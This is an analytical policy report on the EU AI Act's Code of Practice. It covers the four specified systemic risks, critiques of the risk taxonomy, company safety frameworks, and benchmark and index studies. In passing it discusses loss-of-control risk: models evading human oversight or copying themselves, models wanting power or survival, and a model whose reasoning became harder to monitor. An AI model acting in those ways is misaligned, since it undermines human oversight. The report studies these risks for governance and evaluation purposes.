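The provider's answer on discrimination will probably depend on the first essential characteristic. The provider might find similar bias in the new model and an older one, and conclude that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. Another provider with the same test results might reason that recruiters let a model rank applicants unsupervised only because it is so capable, so the harm does depend on its advanced capabilities. Both arguments are possible because the Act's phrase "specific to" can be read in more than one way, and Appendix 1 repeats the phrase without explaining it.

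The provider's freedom has limits. Where Appendix 1 is unclear, it should be interpreted in good faith, considering the probability and severity of the harm, and signatories report their process to the AI Office. The three essential characteristics also contain no exception for harms that other laws cover, so a provider cannot use those laws to show that discrimination fails the test, even though the drafters could cite them as a reason to take discrimination off the mandatory list.

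A provider has to analyse the risk of cyber offence before it can conclude that its model adds little danger. It still exercises judgement in that analysis, choosing how many attack scenarios to develop and in how much detail, and setting the criteria for an acceptable level of risk. For discrimination, the provider can stop before this analysis, without developing any scenarios.

### The academic categories beside Appendix 1

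The following comparison between the 13 categories of Uuk and colleagues and Appendix 1 is this report's own. Several of the matches are partial.

| Academic category | Closest match in Appendix 1 | Its role there |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Loss of control | Specified risk |
| Democracy | Democratic processes; also part of harmful manipulation | Example; specified risk |
| Discrimination | Non-discrimination; discriminatory bias | Example; source |
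| Economy | Economic security, with no mention of jobs or inequality | Example |
| Environment | The environment | Example |
| Fundamental rights | Risks to fundamental rights | Type of risk |
| Governance | None | None |
| Harms to non-humans | Non-human welfare | Example |
| Information | Harmful manipulation; false content | Specified risk; example |
| Irreversible change | Difficult or impossible to reverse | Contributing characteristic |
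| Power | Concentration of power | Example |
| Security | Cyber offence; risks to public security | Specified risk; type of risk |
| Warfare | CBRN | Specified risk |

Only five of the academic list's 13 categories correspond even partly to a specified risk. Six appear mainly as examples, so a signatory must consider them but may decide that they are not systemic. Irreversibility has moved from the categories to the characteristics, where it fits better. Appendix 1 also includes public health and critical sectors, which are missing from the academic list.

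The two lists differ more in their sources of risk. Many of the 50 sources in the academic list lie outside the model, whereas nearly all of the Code's 37 describe the model, its release or its users. That focus makes sense for a document addressed to companies, but it means the Code omits races between developers, even though experts rate them among the most severe risks and the signatories are the developers taking part.

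The overlap does not show that the drafters used the academic paper, because both groups worked from the Act's definition and recital 110 and would have arrived at many of the same entries anyway. The drafters said they consulted international frameworks such as the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, and reports from the United Nations and the OECD. Lawyers at Freshfields also thought, in *EU AI Act unpacked #19*, that the first draft's risk types seemed to draw on international sources such as the G7 code.

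The match that most suggests influence is non-human welfare, which is not in recital 110 and first appeared in the second draft. But the drafters had just received 354 submissions, and any of them could have proposed it. The drafters do not credit Uuk and colleagues in Appendix 1 or in their notes on how they changed the taxonomy, so these texts contain no direct evidence of influence.

### Hugging Face's objection

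Hugging Face, a company that runs a large platform for sharing AI models, argued that the drafters had chosen the wrong risks. Its *EU AI Act* (2024), a blog post about the first draft, called the list a narrow set that included "remote and unlikely hazards". The company considered CBRN risks remote and loss of control speculative, and thought that manipulation depended too much on context to be evaluated in a model alone. It considered automated AI research at most a factor in other risks, not a risk itself. It found cyber offence and discrimination better grounded.

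Hugging Face argued that the list missed the most likely cause of large-scale harm, which was companies putting immature AI into important services without anyone intending harm. A fault in AI-generated code might cause a worldwide outage like the 2024 CrowdStrike outage. A public agency might deny people unemployment benefits because a model summarised their circumstances incorrectly. Hugging Face proposed categories based on such mechanisms: careless deployment in critical settings, threats to information security that come with scale, and abuse that AI makes much easier to scale up. It also wanted independent researchers, not developers, to lead in defining and studying the risks.

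Hugging Face explained the drafters' choice by saying that several large developers had already published safety policies on the same topics and would readily agree to them. The choice would favour those developers over smaller ones, which rely more on shared research and could not easily build their own tests for poorly understood dangers. Hugging Face has its own interest in lighter duties for small and open developers, but the second draft partly supports its explanation. One of the drafters' criteria was whether existing work, including work by providers, had shown that parts of a risk could be assessed. A company's past research priorities could therefore help determine its legal commitments.

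Other groups had similar complaints. CDT (2024) wrote that the first draft neglected evidence of current harm to fundamental rights in favour of "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood".

The drafters' notes and later statements contain a reply to Hugging Face, though they do not seem to name it. They argued that a mandatory list should cover risks that are specific to the most advanced models and that a provider can meaningfully assess, and that other laws can deal with many harms from deployment. The list is also only a minimum. In the third draft, the drafters explained that they had left room for additional risks to avoid "locking in an inappropriately small set".

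The burden on small developers should also be limited. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs and vice-chairs say they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. They warn that hundreds of models could pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years, and urge the Commission to clarify that the duties cover only risks specific to frontier capabilities.

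This answers the complaint about small companies well, but it answers the complaint about careless deployment less well. The outage in Hugging Face's example could count as a major accident under Appendix 1, and "lack of performance reliability" is among the sources. But the outage would have to pass the same test as discrimination, and a provider could argue that weaker models write faulty code too. That argument would be stronger if the Commission did what the chairs ask.

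Hugging Face's argument against the risks on the list has held up less well, because it was based on the models of 2024 and today's are far more capable. Hugging Face still held this position in March 2025, when its *EU AI Act* (2025) objected that the third draft would "enshrine two of the most problematic categories of systemic risk".

The dispute could reopen when the Code is reviewed. The chairs recommended regular reviews, such as every two years, with emergency updates only in exceptional cases. On a two-year schedule, the first review would fall in mid-2027.

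## Assessing AI models against the risk categories

Reviewers of the Code can look at how the four specified risks have worked in practice. Companies have built safety frameworks around them, and researchers have sorted public tests by these risks. The AI Office has been able to enforce the related duties since August 2026.

### What the companies cover and publish

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, names only the four specified risks. It is the public summary of the company's safety framework under the Code and also serves as its framework under California's frontier AI law. For CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control, OpenAI estimates how probable and how severe the harm would be, and has set three capability tiers for each risk. A model reaches the second cyber tier, for example, if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets for a small organisation.

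Harmful manipulation has no such tiers. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release works better against influence operations than testing before release. The upper two CBRN tiers describe only biological and chemical threats, because OpenAI believes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting.

Anthropic's December 2025 Frontier Compliance Framework covers all four risks. Its older, voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework treats CBRN, cyber and harmful manipulation as forms of misuse. The framework has no category called loss of control, but its sections on misalignment and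 automated machine-learning research cover much of that risk.

| Specified risk | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Yes, mainly biological and chemical | Yes | Yes |
| Cyber offence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes, with partly exploratory tiers | Yes, together with AI sabotage | In part, as exploratory work on misalignment |
| Harmful manipulation | Named, without tiers | Yes | Yes |

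None of these documents assesses a further systemic risk, such as large-scale discrimination. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), the company's July account of how its work fits the Code, does not assess one either. Anthropic studies discrimination, child safety and elections, and publishes research on discriminatory output, but does not present this work as an assessment of systemic risk under the AI Act.

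OpenAI's definition may make such an assessment less likely. Its only figures are more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses "arising from a single incident", and the harm from a hiring model that wrongly rejects 200,000 people over three years does not arise from a single incident.

The public documents are only part of the record, however. Under the Code, signatories send the AI Office their full framework and a Model Report for each model, which covers how they identified and analysed its risks. They have to publish summaries only as far as this helps to assess or reduce the risks. OpenAI also publishes details in the system cards that accompany its major releases. A signatory may therefore have considered discrimination, decided that it was not systemic and told the AI Office why, without outsiders knowing. The companies clearly work from the list of four risks, but nobody outside the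 AI Office can tell whether they take the Code's second route seriously.

### An early count of test questions

To show what a model can do, providers often start with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked how many of these questions relate to the risk sources in the Code.

Researchers reviewed the public documentation of five large developers and picked five benchmarks that these companies used, then added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. The six contain 194,955 questions. The largest, MMLU, consists of exam questions in 57 subjects, and another, BBQ, tests for social bias. Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand, using 13 capabilities and 9 propensities from the Code. The researchers then tried three language models on the same sample and used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed best with the experts,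 to label all the questions. Its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities on Cohen's kappa, a measure that allows for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1.

On average across the six benchmarks, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned hallucination and 31.2% concerned reliability (a question can count towards several categories). Only 31 questions concerned offensive cyber capabilities, and 17 concerned CBRN. The benchmarks had no questions on whether a model can evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research, all of which matter for loss of control.

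The figure for hallucination is probably inflated. Almost any factual question in MMLU, for example, can count towards it, because a wrong answer might be a hallucination. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that this confuses not knowing something with making it up.

The low figures depend heavily on which benchmarks the team chose. Its survey of company documents found that OpenAI and Anthropic used tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, but none of these tests are among the six benchmarks. The team also left out coding benchmarks and specialised evaluations by outside groups such as METR and Apollo Research. The study is good evidence that a provider cannot meet its duties with general benchmarks alone, but poor evidence that companies weren't testing for loss of control, even in 2025.

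The Code does not specify which sources belong to which of the four risks, so Prandi and colleagues made their own mapping. They assigned hallucination and bias to harmful manipulation, and found that 88.2% of all questions related to that risk. But only 642 questions, or about 0.3%, concerned a model's ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. Whether manipulation is the best-tested of the four risks or a badly neglected one therefore depends on the mapping.

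### A public index of the four risks

The Systemic Risk Index from the research group EuroSafeAI goes further and grades models on each of the four risks. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) describes the September 2026 version, which uses 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks and covers 18 models.

Models may have seen public benchmarks in training, so the original wording of an item does not count towards the grade. The team rewords each item, for example in a more casual tone, or asks the model to reconsider its first answer. It also places the request in a longer scenario that gives the model a job and invented documents. Fixed rules or two language models then score the responses, with higher scores for safer behaviour. A human rater checked a sample of 96 altered items and judged that 83% still tested the same harm as the original,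 but only 67% of those on manipulation did.

Users can choose between an average and a worst-case score. The average includes every altered version of an item, while the worst-case score takes the lowest result for each item and then averages those. The choice can separate models that otherwise look the same:

| Model | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 35.8 |

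Scores for the 18 models fall by 14 to 37 points when the lowest of several scores is used instead of their average. Some fall is inevitable, because the lowest score can't be higher than the average, and random variation widens the gap. Still, the worst case seems the better guide for CBRN and cyber offence, where an attacker can rephrase a request until the model complies. The average may be more informative for harms that build up over millions of ordinary conversations.

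The index also lets users take a model's general capability into account. If *s* is the safety score, *c* the capability score and *w* the weight on capability, the result is

score = *s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

With no weight on capability (*w* = 0), a capable model with *s* = 90 and *c* = 60 scores 90, and a weak model with *s* = 60 and *c* = 10 scores 60. At *w* = 0.5, the weak model scores higher, with about 73 against 60. At *w* = 1, safe behaviour no longer affects the score, and the least capable model scores highest.

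The AI Act ties systemic risk to what the most advanced models can do, which is a good legal reason to include capability. A weak model that agrees to every harmful request may also give little help. But the index takes *c* from a measure of general intelligence, which may differ from a model's skill in virology or hacking. The Act also gives no basis for choosing a particular value of *w*.

The four categories also rest on very different amounts of evidence. The score for harmful manipulation uses eleven benchmarks. Some fit the category well, such as one that tests the model with requests to persuade people for an unethical purpose. Others measure how the model rates political leaders or whom it considers a country's role models, which seems only loosely related to the Code's "strategic distortion" of beliefs. The score for loss of control depends on a single benchmark of forced-choice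 questions about whether the model wants things like power or survival. It doesn't test whether the model could escape anyone's control. The published grades weight all four categories equally, so this one questionnaire determines a quarter of the total.

Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge the uneven coverage and do not present the index as proof of compliance. Its grades mostly reflect whether a model agrees to help with something harmful, whereas OpenAI's tiers describe what the model could do. A model can therefore have a good grade for CBRN and still belong in a high CBRN tier.

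### The AI Office begins to enforce

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative and reads the requests as a sign that it now expects companies to have their documents ready. The Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models.

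Before enforcement began, the Commission and the Code's signatories discussed some of the gaps in measurement. In March 2026 they talked about how to identify scenarios of harmful manipulation and considered pooling companies' forecasts of when models might reach more dangerous levels of capability, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that in July they turned to data on how people use the models. Such data could supplement pre-release tests, which fits OpenAI's view of manipulation. But the data can reveal a campaign only after it has started, so it is a weak basis for deciding whether to release a model.

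The AI Office is commissioning its own tests for CBRN risks. SecureBio (2026) announced that it would develop biological evaluations for the Office as part of a consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI. If the Office runs the same tests on every provider's model, it will depend less on what each company chooses to measure.

### One category, different yardsticks

Biological risk is probably the best test of whether a shared category produces comparable results, because the companies agree that it belongs on the list and have worked on it for years. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, finds that the results are not comparable, with providers using different methods, baselines and reporting formats. GovAI, a research institute that also belongs to the consortium, adds that evaluations have mostly covered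 ordinary public releases, and that the AI Office can see little of how companies respond to worrying findings.

The choice of baseline alone can change how risky a model appears. OpenAI's second CBRN tier depends on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Suppose another provider compares its model with everything available in 2026, including older chatbots. Even if its model gave a novice the same help, the measured improvement would be smaller because the comparison group would already have good assistance. The AI Office couldn't tell from the two companies' "CBRN" results which model was more dangerous, even if both had reported truthfully.

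GovAI makes nine recommendations and gives priority to five:

- evaluate the biological risks of trusted access programmes, which give selected users special access
- set up processes to monitor biological risk after release, escalate concerns and report incidents
- report how well safeguards work and how they hold up against misuse
- link each capability threshold to a named response
- report in a standard format how much a model helps with biological tasks

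The last of these would help most with comparing models, but only if the format also fixes the baseline. Otherwise the AI Office would receive results in the same format that measure different things. The third needs more groundwork because GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* found no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective. Some of the recommendations depend on new guidance from the Office or a revised Code.

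### A taxonomy of decisions

A standard format would still leave many judgements to the companies. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, proposes that the AI Office maintain a second, public taxonomy that classifies providers' safety decisions instead of harms. It could follow the stages of the Code, from identifying risks to monitoring after release, and mark the steps where a provider must make a choice that science alone can't settle. Providers would enter their decisions and the principles behind them. They could still decide as they liked, but the Office could see which were outliers and ask why.

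Martino Lena gives the example of the system card for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a request in a test of dangerous capabilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. If a model completed 60 of 100 tasks, failed 20 and refused 20, its capability score would be 80% under OpenAI's rule, but 60% if refusals counted as failures. OpenAI's rule is more cautious because it risks overestimating the danger. In the EuroSafeAI index, the same 20 refusals would generally improve the model's grade.

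Another example is OpenAI's decision to release Astra even though the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. The company treated Astra's underlying alignment as the main safeguard. Martino Lena accepts that such decisions may be defensible, but objects that nothing requires the company to present them as decisions.

The proposal seems useful mainly as an index to information scattered across long documents, since OpenAI had already disclosed both choices. The proposal would not stop a company from entering a few vague sentences under each heading, because Martino Lena deliberately leaves open what a good justification looks like. Someone at the AI Office would also have to decide which choices deserve a heading, just as the drafters had to select risks.

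### Signs that a taxonomy is failing

An empty row for CBRN is good news in a record of incidents, but in a table of tests it means that nobody has tested for that risk. Readers may miss the difference. In a small survey by Emmerson and colleagues, only 12 of 21 people who had explored the index agreed that they could tell a missing measurement from a poor result. A row with one weak test, like loss of control in that index, is even more misleading because it produces a grade. Anyone who publishes such a table should show how much evidence supports each cell.

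A second warning sign is that assessors sort the same case differently. AI that automates AI research had its own category in the Code's first draft. OpenAI now places self-improvement under loss of control, while Google DeepMind keeps machine-learning research separate. Readers can allow for one such difference if they know about it, but it will distort any count of how companies perform on "loss of control". The AI Office could look for more cases cheaply by having several assessors separately classify the same 50 incidents and measuring their agreement. Low agreement on a category would show that its definition needs work. Prandi and colleagues ran this kind of check, but their experts belonged to one team, so they probably agreed more easily than rival companies would.

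Some incidents and hazards will fit nowhere. ESM3, the protein-design model that Qureshi and colleagues examined, fits the CBRN category, but they find the Act's wording ambiguous on whether the duties for systemic risk apply to such models. Failures that arise from several models together have no obvious place in any one provider's report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act is also unclear about how serious an incident must be before a provider has to report it. In September 2026, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems", though the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. A register with an "other" field, and a person who regularly reads its entries, would at least bring such cases to light.

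A risk can disappear because nobody can measure it well, and this is the hardest failure to notice. The drafters dropped discrimination from the mandatory list after making ease of assessment one of their criteria. Harmful manipulation is still on the list, but OpenAI has no tiers for it, and its CBRN tiers barely cover nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI kept these categories and explained what was missing, which is much better than dropping them because the AI Office can see the gaps and ask for a better method or commission one, as it has done for biological tests.
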